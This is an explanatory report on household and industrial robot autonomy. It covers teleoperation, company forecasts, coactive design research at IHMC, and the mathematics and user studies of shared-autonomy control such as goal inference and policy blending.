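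### Why the makers call today's help temporary

The makers also believe that help makes itself unnecessary:

1. A robot doing real work meets objects and rooms that its engineers never thought to include in the laboratory.
2. When a person takes over or corrects it, the recording shows both the difficulty and a way out of it.
3. Engineers train the next model on such recordings, and it needs help less often.
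4. A robot that needs less help is cheaper and more useful, so customers buy more of them, which brings in more recordings.

Levine calls this loop a flywheel. He thinks more about when it will start than about when a household robot will be finished. Teleoperation can start it early because it lets a company sell a robot that cannot yet do the chores by itself. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Bernt Børnich, chief executive of 1X, presented the first NEO deliveries as an experiment in which customers collectively help the robots learn. Børnich calls this a kind of social contract, though SMARTmania notes that the company promises the robot will also work for owners who share no data. Børnich told NVIDIA's podcast that robots "have to live and learn among us" to pick up habits such as being careful around a pet.

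The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) starts its factory robot, AIR, on every new job under a human operator, so the robot is useful from the first shift. The company records each run and trains its software on the recordings until the robot can do the job itself, "typically within a month". The operator then stays on hand for anything the robot has not seen before, and the company does not promise that the robot will stop needing help.

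Human help can also become easier to give before robots stop needing it. While Levine's team was developing a model called π0.5, people at first controlled the robots by teleoperation. Once the model was good enough, the team found that someone could improve it by standing nearby and telling the robot, for example, to pick up the cup and then put it in the sink. A spoken correction takes seconds and needs no special equipment or training, so in principle the robot's owner could give it.

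Two companies are trying to depend less on human demonstrations. Musk said in October that Tesla has no "vast fleet" of robots collecting data as its cars do, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla therefore plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". 1X's newer software for NEO generates a video of the robot doing what its owner asked, and a second model converts the video into movements. eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* explains that successful attempts reinforce what the robot has learned and failed ones give it new data, so it no longer has to wait for engineers to collect examples.

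Patel asked Levine why household robots should take only five years when self-driving cars, which Google began working on in 2009, had only recently reached the public. Levine replied that software now recognises objects and situations far more reliably than it did in 2009, and that language models give robots some common sense, such as what a slippery-floor sign implies. He also thinks household mistakes are easier to learn from than driving mistakes. A parent would let a child try washing the dishes alone, but not learn to drive alone, because a child can recover from breaking a plate. Similarly, a robot that folds a T-shirt badly can see the result, fix it and do better next time.

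This reply is more persuasive for handling T-shirts than for using a hot stove. 1X evidently agrees, because it will block NEO from cooking at first. Household robots will therefore have to learn some chores under the same constraints as self-driving cars.

The argument also assumes that robots will keep needing less help after the easy gains. The first thousand hours in homes will teach a robot a lot about cups and towels, but many later hours may teach it nothing new until something unusual happens, such as a pipe bursting. When Patel asked Levine whether it would take a hundred or a thousand times more data, Levine answered that nobody knows, and that his company was still working out which kinds of data lead to which abilities. Because robots learn, we have good reason to expect them to need less help each year, but we can't tell from this how much they will still need in 2030.

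### Machines that do not drink or tire

Robotaxi operators' main argument for replacing drivers is safety. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate in February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), said that impairment, distraction and speeding contribute to the vast majority of preventable road deaths. A computer does not drink, tire or look at its phone, so if it also drives at least as well as a sober and attentive person, replacing drivers will save lives. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, for the same hearing, Smith (2026) said that about 100 Americans die in traffic every day, and told senators about a three-year-old whose pregnant mother had been killed by a drunk driver.

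Most of the dispute is about whether the computer drives as well as that sober person. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have over the same mileage, but a machine can also make mistakes that few people would. SFist cited reports of more than 20 Waymo cars in Austin driving past stopped school buses that had their stop signs out. Because the cars share software, a single flaw can endanger more people than one drunk driver would, but engineers can also correct the whole fleet at once.

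Cars can also reduce drunk driving while leaving a person in control, for example by not starting when they detect alcohol on the driver's breath. The safety argument supports autonomy only to the extent that self-driving cars save more lives than such features.

If machines are safer, it makes sense to let them overrule people. Waymo told a senator that its remote staff have never driven its cars on US roads, and the cars can reject staff suggestions, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A robotaxi that chooses its own manoeuvres and can reject a person's advice is about as clear an example of an autonomous agent as any robot now in use.

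The argument does not apply well to housework. Folding laundry is already safe, so a robot that takes over the job prevents almost no injuries, and NEO brings 30 kilograms of moving machinery into the room. For household robots, safety is mainly an obstacle to autonomy. Embodied AI addresses it through the robot's body instead of its judgement, by keeping the motors in the torso so that the arms are light and give way when they touch someone.

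### People who cannot operate a robot

A robot can extend someone's abilities only if that person can direct it. A feature that keeps a car in its lane doesn't help a blind person, who cannot legally drive. Peña told the Senate that Waymo gives blind and low-vision riders a way to travel independently, and that it could also help older people and people whose disabilities prevent them from getting a licence. In the home, someone with severe tremor or dementia may be unable to steer a robotic arm or check its plan, and would need a machine that works with very little direction.

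Humanoid makers say they want to help elderly people. Musk said at Davos that it would be great to have a robot to look after an elderly parent, as eNCA reported in *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all*. 1X also hopes to help elderly and disabled people eventually, but the company admits it is still refining these uses, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

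This argument is incomplete because a robot that needs no direction from its user can still depend on someone else. Taxi drivers have long carried blind passengers, and a remote operator could make the bed for someone with arthritis. The case for autonomy therefore rests on cost and privacy. Care can take many hours a day, and by the invented figures above, eight hours would cost $248 with a full-time operator and about $53 with one operator for every forty robots.

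Privacy matters too, because the operator sees through the robot's cameras. Someone who needs help with washing might well prefer a robot that works without an operator. 1X lets owners mark rooms that NEO may not enter, such as the bathroom, but owners then have to clean those rooms themselves.

### What they have forecast, and when

The forecasts are easier to check than the arguments. Fortune (2025) summarised an earnings call on which Musk set out Tesla's plans for that year, and The Irish Times covered his later forecast at Davos in *Tesla to sell Optimus robots to public next year, Elon Musk says* (2026). The table quotes the speaker directly where the words are on record.

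| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Musk | Several thousand Optimus robots built in 2025, and unsupervised driving in Austin by June 2025 | Fortune |
| September 2025 | Levine | A robot doing a useful job for real customers: "I'm really hoping it'll be more like one or two" years | Patel |
| September 2025 | Levine | Years until robots can run a household: "I think five is a good median" | Patel |
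| January 2026 | Musk | Optimus on sale to the public "by the end of next year" | Gigafact |
| April 2026 | 1X | First NEO deliveries "planned for 2026", and capacity for "100,000+" a year by the end of 2027 | 1X |
| October 2026 | Musk | Optimus delivered to outside companies around the end of 2027 | Lambert |

Tesla's dates have slipped. In October 2026, the company described the Optimus robots coming off its new line as the first it had built of production quality, nearly a year after the date by which it had aimed to make several thousand. In January, Musk had expected to sell the robots to the public by the end of 2027, but by October he expected the customers at that point to be industrial companies. He said the hands, durability and AI still needed work. Tesla's robotaxis had by then covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus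 Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), while Waymo had reported in February that its own had covered nearly 200 million.

Several of the forecasts predict deliveries, not autonomy. 1X could ship 100,000 robots a year and still have people steering them through every difficult chore. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, saw a major gap between what NEO could do and the autonomous robot 1X was promising for 2026. Figure has been more careful. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company warned in September 2026 that nobody had solved general humanoid robotics, even as it reported progress in unfamiliar homes.

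Levine's household forecast bears most directly on 2030, and he gave it reluctantly. He first said only that it would take less than ten years if his field was "a bit lucky", and he named a figure after Patel narrowed the range. He also expects robots to take on wider jobs gradually, from making the coffee to running the coffee shop, with people overseeing whatever the robots do less well. During that period, he said, "robot plus human is much better than just human or just robot".

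## The view that robots and people will keep sharing control

Levine expects people to help robots for some years and then mostly stop. Other researchers think people will keep helping, and that "tool or agent" is the wrong way to frame the question. In their view, a more capable robot usually depends on people in new ways, and people come to depend on it too. Much of this work comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which also builds humanoid robots.

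Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, explain the idea with a blind person and a guide dog. The person needs the dog to get around. Having the dog creates a second need, to control where it leads, because even a perfect guide dog doesn't know that its owner wants to go to the chemist.

### A robot that asks for advice

In ordinary teleoperation, a robot in difficulty can't ask for help, even when a little advice would be enough. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999), in *Collaborative Control*, proposed collaborative control, in which the robot works as a peer and asks the person questions. The system would treat the person as an "imprecise, limited source of information". Fong (2002) later described the robot and person more cautiously as "partners (if not peers)". His doctoral thesis, also called *Collaborative Control*, recommends the method for jobs such as operating several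 vehicles or controlling a planetary rover, where one person can't easily steer all the time.

In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) had eight volunteers use a handheld computer to drive a small wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory. An indicator blinked on the screen when the robot sent a question, such as "Can I drive through?", which came with a picture from its front camera. The researchers provoked some questions by feeding the robot false temperature readings or secretly stalling its motors.

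The questions helped novices understand what had gone wrong, but people didn't always answer them carefully. When the robot stopped because of the false temperature readings and asked for a new safety limit, two volunteers set the limit as high as they could so that it wouldn't interrupt them again. The robot also kept asking about its battery, because the voltage fluctuated as it drove, and one man compared the questions to spam. Another got tired of answering and ignored the robot until it would no longer move.

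Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource and that people stop giving it if a robot asks too often. They didn't compare collaborative control with ordinary remote driving, so their study can't show whether the robot's questions made anyone drive better.

Whether a robot that asks people questions counts as an autonomous agent depends on what it does when nobody answers. Fong's robot stayed put for some safety problems until the person replied, but it decided other questions itself once the time ran out. Robotaxis now use a similar arrangement and can reject a remote assistant's advice.

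### What each side must observe, predict and direct

Coactive design turns the idea of mutual dependence into a procedure for engineers. Johnson and colleagues set three requirements:

- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and situation.
- Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability: each can influence the other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

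On the cup errand, the owner needs to see whether the gripper has missed the handle, know where the arm will go next and be able to move it. The requirements also apply to the robot, which has to detect that its owner has stepped into its path.

Designers break a job into steps and ask who could do each step and who could help. They colour the performer green if it can do the step reliably, yellow if it sometimes fails, orange if it has only part of the ability, and red if it has none. Separate colours show whether a helper would be essential, make success more likely, save time or be unable to help. A dependency is "hard" if the job requires the help and "soft" if the help only improves the result.

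In *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023), Calvert, Anderson and colleagues applied this method to a humanoid called Nadia and a door with a lever handle. An operator at a computer built a sequence of movements, tested each one on the robot and saved the sequence for Nadia to repeat. The table shows what the operator needed at each step and what the system provided.

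| Step | To observe | To predict | To direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | Position of the door and walls: a noisy 3D scan | Whether the robot will hit something, or be able to reach the handle: no tool yet | Where the robot stands: a ring with footprints that the operator drags across the floor |
| Grasp the handle | Exact position of the handle: video and a printed marker, neither precise enough | How the arm will bend: a ghost image of the arm | Position of the hand: a virtual hand that the operator drags |
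| Turn the lever | Whether the latch has opened: the operator's own judgement | Whether the movement will open the latch: no way to know | The movement itself: adjust it and try again |

The table shows where a remote operator would have trouble. Nadia's operator could not locate the handle precisely on the screen and had to look at the door directly. If the latch didn't open, the operator could also walk up and push on the robot's hand to feel the forces involved. An operator in another building could do neither, so a better way to locate the handle would help them more than better footstep planning, which already worked. *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024) likewise describes the grasp as one of the most sensitive parts of the process, because many combinations of hand and handle need very precise alignment.

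Building the sequence took 33 minutes, and Nadia then went through the door in 35 seconds. The 2023 paper calls this run fully automatic. But *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same work and says a person teleoperated the walk through the doorway.

IHMC had earlier used coactive design in a simulated disaster-response competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Twenty-six teams controlled a simulated humanoid over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The IHMC team first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. This often failed because the robot couldn't check whether it was holding the hose, and the replay didn't let the operator check.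 The team then let the operator step through the replay, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

Over five hose runs, the operator used 50 of these scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time. The team had also kept a clumsier, joint-by-joint control for the arm. It accounted for only 1% of arm commands, but the team credits it with saving three runs.

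IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. This result is encouraging for coactive design, but it doesn't show that sharing control caused the win. The teams differed in many ways, and IHMC had put a lot of work into making its robot walk reliably.

### Three myths about deployment

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) applies similar reasoning to the organisations that buy and use robots. Three of the myths matter most for deployment.

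Bradshaw and colleagues dispute the idea that "autonomous systems" are autonomous. They point out that even a simple machine can seem autonomous if its job is narrow enough. A home thermostat works well by itself in a house but would not work outdoors in Antarctica. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a robot is autonomous without also learning which conditions it can handle, and somebody has to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

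Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that people and machines would still need to collaborate even if machines became fully autonomous. They consider the US Navy's hope of running large ships with smaller crews by using more autonomous machines short-sighted. They compare a fully autonomous machine to a colleague who does every task perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone, which is a serious problem when goals keep changing. They add that nearly all the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including military drones, Mars rovers and disaster robots, relied on human experts, and not only because the machines were limited.

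Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) warned defence buyers in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* that people who operate automated equipment also have to monitor it. Buyers tend to believe that a machine simply replaces a person or multiplies what one person can do, and Mindell rejects much the same idea.

These are good reasons for a buyer to budget for people, but they don't establish how many are needed. The extra monitoring might take one full-time operator per robot, or one for every forty. The examples also come from difficult settings, as Mindell's do, and Bradshaw and colleagues accept that leaving people out can make sense for some factory jobs. Mutual dependence can also be trivial. A robot vacuum depends on someone to empty it and pick up socks, but that person hardly shares control of the cleaning.

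### Whether a robot can be a teammate

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues wanted machines to function less like tools and more like teammates. Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate", arguing that it encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers have and people lack, such as enormous databases and superhuman sensors. He also thinks it obscures people's responsibility for what machines do, and he would rather call robots powerful tools that people operate.

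Some of Fong's volunteers formed mistaken ideas about their robot. One thought it would keep asking a question until the person gave an answer it liked, when it was only applying cautious safety rules. Another complained that the robot seemed to "decide how to use me". Nobody had told the volunteers that the robot was a teammate, so a robot's questions alone can give people such ideas.

The IHMC researchers answered part of Shneiderman's objection before he made it. Johnson and colleagues agree that words like "teamwork" and "collaboration" are too abstract to guide engineers, so they replace them with the three requirements. None of these calls for a robot with a face or a personality. In the hose task, the operator used a virtual arm that turned red when a position was out of reach, which is the sort of display Shneiderman recommends. Bradshaw and colleagues also say that only people can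 be responsible for outcomes and decide how much authority a machine gets. The philosopher Sven Nyholm similarly accepts that people and robots can act together while the people remain in charge.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how to describe robots than about how to build them. Shneiderman has the better case on how to describe them, because the word "teammate" is of little use to engineers who know the three requirements, and customers who don't know the requirements may take the word literally.

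### A lasting arrangement or a stage

The difference between hard and soft dependencies suggests which kinds of sharing could last. If a person helps because the robot can't do something, the help can end once the robot learns to do it. Johnson and colleagues decided against building software to recognise the hose because they believed it would never be as reliable as the operator. By 2026, IHMC's newer humanoid, Alex, found doors and their handles with its own cameras, without printed markers.

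Calvert and colleagues report that the robot Alex approached and opened a push door in all 11 attempts and a pull door in all 12. In a separate run, someone on the other side pulled the door out of its hand four times, and each time the robot detected the failure and tried again. An expert had written the sequence of actions and could watch or interrupt, but didn't steer the robot.

The 23 successes all came from one laboratory door on one night. Even if the attempts were independent, a series this short can't rule out a true failure rate of about one in eight. The researchers also left out walking through the doorway, because the robot was not walking well enough and might have damaged itself.

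People now did much of their work before the task began. Alex's first door took an expert about 11 hours to program, and a later one took just under two. Adapting an existing sequence to a break-room door also took nearly two hours, partly because the lever had a stronger spring. At two hours a door, preparing the robot for a building with a hundred different doors would take five working weeks, although the later doors would probably go faster. This work is closer to programming a welding arm than to sharing control with a robot as it moves. A robot that learns from examples might need less preparation. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers have abandoned approaches like theirs in favor of learning, but they think engineers can combine the two.

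Soft dependencies can outlast these improvements, but only where the help is worth the person's time. At the $25 an hour used earlier, two minutes of help costs 83 cents, which is worth paying to save a vase but not to fold a towel more neatly. Some users may also want to take part for its own sake. Someone who eats with a robotic arm whose software blends their commands with the robot's (policy blending) might prefer to keep choosing each mouthful even if the robot could manage alone.

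If shared control lasts, companies in 2030 will need roughly as many operators per robot as they did just after fixing today's early problems. Robots will need less help with each familiar task, but owners will give them harder tasks that require help. If shared control is only a stage, the number of robots will grow much faster than the number of operators, who will mostly prepare robots for new sites and deal with rare failures. A drop in requests for help per task would fit both predictions, so the amount of human time needed per hour of useful robot work is a better measure.

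### Five questions on which the views differ

1. Does more robot autonomy cost the user control? Sheridan and Verplank's scale implies that it does, and Shneiderman's two axes that it need not. Coactive design suggests that users lose control when they can no longer observe, predict or direct what the robot does.

2. How reliably do robots work unaided? The makers' forecasts require robots to finish long jobs in unfamiliar places. Mindell's history suggests that surprises will keep bringing people back.

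3. How fast is the human attention each robot needs falling? A steep and continuing fall would support the makers' view that help is temporary, while a fall that levels off early would support lasting shared control.

4. Why do high-stakes fields such as surgery and the military keep people in command? If people still make better decisions there, robots have a technical gap to close. If the main reasons are law, liability or professional custom, people could stay in command even after robots become more capable.

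5. Is a supervisor really in control? Someone watching forty robots may have the authority to stop any of them but not notice in time which one to stop. In that case, an arrangement that looks like shared control would leave most of the decisions to the robots.

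## How shared control works and what it does to the user's sense of agency

To test in a laboratory whether a more autonomous robot leaves its user with less control, researchers vary how much a robot arm helps and ask the person at the joystick how it felt. Most of these experiments use shared autonomy, and many aim to help people who have little use of their own arms. A robot hand can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but an ordinary joystick controls only two of these six at a time, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch between them. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, cite interviews with users of assistive arms, who generally didn't try to eat with the robot arms because it took too much effort.

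### Inferring which cup the user wants

Suppose someone is steering an arm towards a shelf with one cup on the left and another on the right. The software has to work out which cup they want before it can guide the hand to the handle. It could ask, but Javdani and colleagues cite research suggesting that people and robots work together less well when the person has to state each goal. Some goals, such as exactly where to put an object down, are also hard to state. The software therefore infers the goal from the joystick, often using Bayes' rule:

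P(goal | input) ∝ P(input | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability of a goal before the latest joystick input, and P(input | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would make that input. The software multiplies the two for each goal and scales the results so they add up to 1.

At first, each cup has a 0.5 probability of being the one the user wants. The user then nudges the joystick left, which is four times as likely if they want the left cup as if they want the right. The left cup scores 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the right cup scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the probability that the user wants the left cup rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.80. A second nudge of the same kind raises it to 0.94.

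To calculate a figure such as four, the software needs a model of how people move. Javdani and colleagues assume that people move fairly efficiently towards what they want. Their model gives each input a penalty that depends on how far it leaves the hand from the goal, and the probability of the input falls exponentially as the penalty rises. A nudge to the left has a small penalty if the user wants the left cup and a larger one if they want the right cup. If the two penalties differ by about 1.4 units, the nudge is four times as likely from a user who wants the left cup as from one who wants the right.

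The figure of 0.94 is correct only if the two nudges are independent evidence. Javdani and colleagues' software runs 50 times a second, so a push lasting a tenth of a second produces five readings. If each reading counted as a separate fourfold clue, a single decision by the user would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. The robot's own movements can also inflate the odds. If the robot steers left and the software then counts the hand's movement to the left as evidence, it raises the probability of its own guess. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only what the user does.

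The robot's help also depends on the starting probabilities. If the user takes the right cup nine mornings out of ten, the left cup starts at 0.1, and two nudges toward it raise that only to 0.64. The robot is therefore more helpful on most mornings but less helpful when the user wants the left cup. The rule also divides all the probability among the goals on the software's list, so if someone reaches for a spoon that isn't on the list, the software may assign a probability close to 1 to a cup.

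Neural networks are an alternative to Bayes' rule for recognising a person's goals. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that do this from gaze, movements or muscle signals. They can be very accurate with enough training data, but they often perform poorly on goals missing from that data.

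### Blending two commands

Once the robot has a goal, it has to combine its own command with the user's. The roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out a general method for this in 2013, called policy blending:

action = (1 − a) × user + a × robot

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the robot's share of control. For example, the user pushes the joystick straight ahead, giving the command (1, 0), where the first number is forward speed and the second is speed to the left. The robot has inferred that the user wants the left cup, so its command is (0.8, 0.6).

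| Robot's share, a | Combined command | Angle from the user's command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0° |
| 0.25 | (0.95, 0.15) | 9° |
| 0.50 | (0.90, 0.30) | 18° |
| 0.75 | (0.85, 0.45) | 28° |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.60) | 37° |

Many older methods are special cases of this formula. An automatic takeover is one, in which a jumps from 0 to 1, and the virtual guides used in surgery are another. The robot's share can stay fixed or change during the task. Farhadi and colleagues say that software often increases it as the robot's estimate of the goal becomes more certain, or adjusts it near obstacles. Designers can also divide the work without blending, by letting the person position the hand while the robot controls its rotation or grip strength.

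### When the robot is confident of the wrong goal

Now suppose the user wants the left cup and steers towards it with the command (0.8, 0.6), but the robot predicts with near certainty that they want the right one and commands (0.8, −0.6). With a at 0.75, the combined command is (0.8, −0.3), so the hand moves right while the user pushes left. Even if the user pushes the joystick fully to the left, (0, 1), the result is (0.6, −0.2), so the hand still moves right. When a is above 0.625, the user can't move the hand left against this robot command, however they push the joystick.

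The user's pushes are also evidence, so they should correct the mistake. If the probability of the right-hand cup has reached 0.94, two pushes that are each four times as likely if the user wants the left-hand cup bring the odds back to about even, and a third raises the left-hand cup to 0.80. The arbitration rule determines how soon the user gets control back. In the version of blending that Javdani and colleagues tested, the robot's confidence rises as the hand approaches the nearest target. This could make a wrong guess harder to undo, because the robot's pull brings the hand closer to the wrong cup.

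Blending can cause an accident even when both commands are safe. With a at 0.5, the two commands above average to (0.8, 0), which sends the hand straight ahead between the cups. If a vase is there, the hand will hit it, though it would have missed the vase under either command alone.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, programmed a partial safeguard into the robot arm for their experiment. The software blended only the direction of movement, and the joystick set the speed. Even with a at 1, the arm stopped when the user let go of the joystick, so the user could still stop it if it was heading for the wrong cup.

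### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that avoids wrong guesses by waiting until it is confident can end up helping too late to be useful. Javdani and colleagues found this when people used a robot arm to spear food with a fork. The blending software was too unsure to help 69% of the time, and it took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough. By then people had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down at the plate.

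Javdani and colleagues' own method starts helping immediately. The software calculates how much each movement would help with each possible goal, weights the results by the goals' probabilities and chooses the best movement overall. If the two cups are equally likely, the leftward and rightward pulls cancel and the robot moves the hand straight ahead, which helps with both. If the left cup's probability rises to 0.80, the robot's command becomes about (0.8, 0.36), which is forward and to the left. If the hand is directly between two goals, no movement helps with both, so the robot waits for the user. This method adds the robot's movement to the user's, whereas blending scales the user's down.

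An exact solution would take too much computation, so the software plans as if it will learn the user's goal at the next moment. This shortcut, called hindsight optimization, lets it react 50 times a second, but it also means the robot will never move just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable because the user is constantly providing information, and people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. Fong's volunteers had made much the same complaint about their robot's questions.

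### Learned controls, corrected commands and requests for permission

Dylan Losey and colleagues trained a neural network to compress examples of arm movements into a few numbers that the joystick can control directly. The effect of a push then depends on the situation. For example, pushing forward might move an empty hand towards a cup but tilt a full cup to pour it. The user no longer has to switch between sets of movements, but the examples largely determine which movements are available, so whoever chose them has already made some of the user's decisions.

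In 2023, Takuma Yoneda and colleagues adapted diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, to shared control. They trained a network to remove random noise from examples of skilled actions. When someone uses the robot, the software adds noise to their command and the network removes it, which shifts the command towards something an expert might have done. The amount of noise plays a similar role to *a* in blending, since a little leaves the command almost unchanged and a lot lets the network replace most of it. This method needs no list of goals, so it could help with the spoon, but it might also "correct" someone who is doing something unusual on purpose.

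These methods alter a movement while the person is making it. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) instead models a robot that can propose an action and request authorisation before acting. The robot can act, advise, ask for permission or stay passive, and the person can take over, evaluate a proposal, ask for advice or stay passive. The result depends on how authority is divided between them and how much attention the person is paying. For example, an attentive person can accept or refuse the robot's suggestion to cross a bridge, but if the person is distracted, the robot may have to fall back on another plan.

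As with Fong's robot, whether this one counts as an autonomous agent depends on what it does when nobody answers. Asking permission for every small hand movement would be tedious, but it could work well for larger steps such as lifting a tea towel off a cup.

### Measuring how much control people feel

The simplest way to measure someone's sense of agency is to ask them. Collier and colleagues had people rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Questionnaires record a considered judgement, which may differ from what someone feels during the movement. To measure that feeling, psychologists often ask people to estimate the delay between an action and its result. People tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the result themselves, an effect called intentional binding. But *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025)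 notes recent doubts about whether such indirect measures predict how well a device will work for people.

Collier and colleagues also propose a measure that software could calculate during a task, the angle between the user's command and the command the robot carries out, as in the last column of the table above. The idea comes from a theory that people compare what happens with what they expected, and feel less in control when the two don't match. In their experiment, people who gave low ratings for control tended to have larger angles. But the angle can't distinguish a welcome correction, such as a 28° turn towards the right handle, from an unwelcome one, such as a 28° turn towards the wrong cup.

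People can feel in control of a robot arm without feeling that it is part of their body, and the reverse, as *Breathe with Me* (Wald, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) explains. In the experiment, 26 people operated a small arm that also rose and fell slightly, either with their own breathing or with a recording of someone else's. They felt more strongly that the arm was part of their body when it followed their own breathing, although this gave them no extra control over the task.

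### Better performance, weaker control

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with blending in two experiments. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less, but felt more in control with blending. They also tended to prefer blending, though with ten people this could have been chance. One said of the new method, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

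The recordings help explain why people disagreed. Some of those who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the task and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, apparently because it was approaching the object differently than they would have. People therefore cared about the robot's route as well as whether it guessed their goal correctly.

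The second experiment was harder and closer to daily life. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people to spear one of three bites of food with a commercially available assistive arm, and analysed the results of 22. Each person tried for five bites under each of four arrangements: direct steering, blending, the new method and full autonomy. People felt less in control at each step from direct steering to full autonomy. The new method was faster and succeeded more often than direct steering or blending, and people liked it better than blending. With the new method, eight of the 22 never switched the joystick to another set of movements, so they left most of the arm's movements to the robot but still chose the bite.

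Full autonomy was the fastest option, but on average people ranked it below steering the arm themselves. That difference could have been due to chance. One participant complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted." The robot chose the bite as well as the movement, so the experiment doesn't show how people would feel about a fully autonomous arm that brought them the food they asked for. I expect that choosing the food would matter a great deal to people using the arm to eat.

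Collier and colleagues separated the two more cleanly, because their robot always knew which object to grasp. They had 24 people guide an arm to a small can with the robot's share of control (a) set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, without telling them the setting. As the robot's share increased, the hand took shorter paths and people felt less in control, even though the robot never guessed wrong. People could usually detect a change of 0.2 in the robot's share, but not one of 0.1.

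Across all the trials, people who felt more in control tended to take longer paths, with a correlation of 0.52. The level of assistance, a, affected both path length and the feeling of control, so the correlation doesn't show that efficiency itself makes people feel less in control. The 120 ratings came from only 24 people, which makes the statistical evidence weaker than if they had come from 120. Some people took nearly the shortest path with a high a and still rated their control above neutral, so a designer may be able to provide a lot of help without greatly reducing the user's feeling of control.

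In the second part of the experiment, people used a dial to set the level of assistance themselves, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), while grasping a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. They kept it near 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, near 1 in 20%, and at 0 in only 5%. The dial started at 0.5 and many people never touched it, so we can't conclude that they wanted an even split. But nearly full assistance was much more popular than none, even though it had weakened people's sense of agency earlier. People may be willing to give up some of that feeling if the robot makes the job easier.

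In other experiments, people made the opposite choice. Collier and colleagues describe one by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, where people could adjust the arbitration rule. They chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying the best one.

### Whether the trade-off is fixed

One recent experiment contradicts the pattern. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people operate a pair of robot arms by moving two handles. The participants picked up blocks, put test tubes in a rack, and held a tube with one arm while inserting a block with the other. Ten people worked without help. For another ten, the robot sometimes took over one arm based on the geometry of the task. For the last ten, it did so when sensors suggested that the person was frustrated, stressed, tired or sad.

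On a scale from 0 to 10, people without help rated their overall control at 5.8, compared with 6.5 for those with geometry-based help and 7.4 for those with emotion-based help. The group with the highest rating completed the smallest share of the test-tube task, so better performance is not an obvious explanation. The emotion sensors probably don't explain the difference either, because the software identified people's states correctly only about 26% of the time. People may have felt more in control because the handle moved in their hand whenever the robot took over, letting them feel what it was doing. The difference may also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people and there was no statistical test of the ratings.

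Yang and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested another way around the trade-off, letting users program the robot themselves. They surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34, who watched a video of a household robot and read about four versions of it. One version acted on its own, one learned from its user's demonstrations, a professional operated one remotely, and the user operated the other remotely. Participants rated how much agency they would feel with each. The table gives the ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

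| Who programs or operates the robot | Someone steers it | It acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| A third party | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Users' sense of control is 0.9 points lower when the robot acts on its own than when they steer it, but no lower than when a stranger steers it. Greater autonomy might therefore take away very little sense of control from the owner of a home robot that depends on the company's remote operators. Trust can change this, since the model predicts a score of 2.6 when the user trusts the remote operator.

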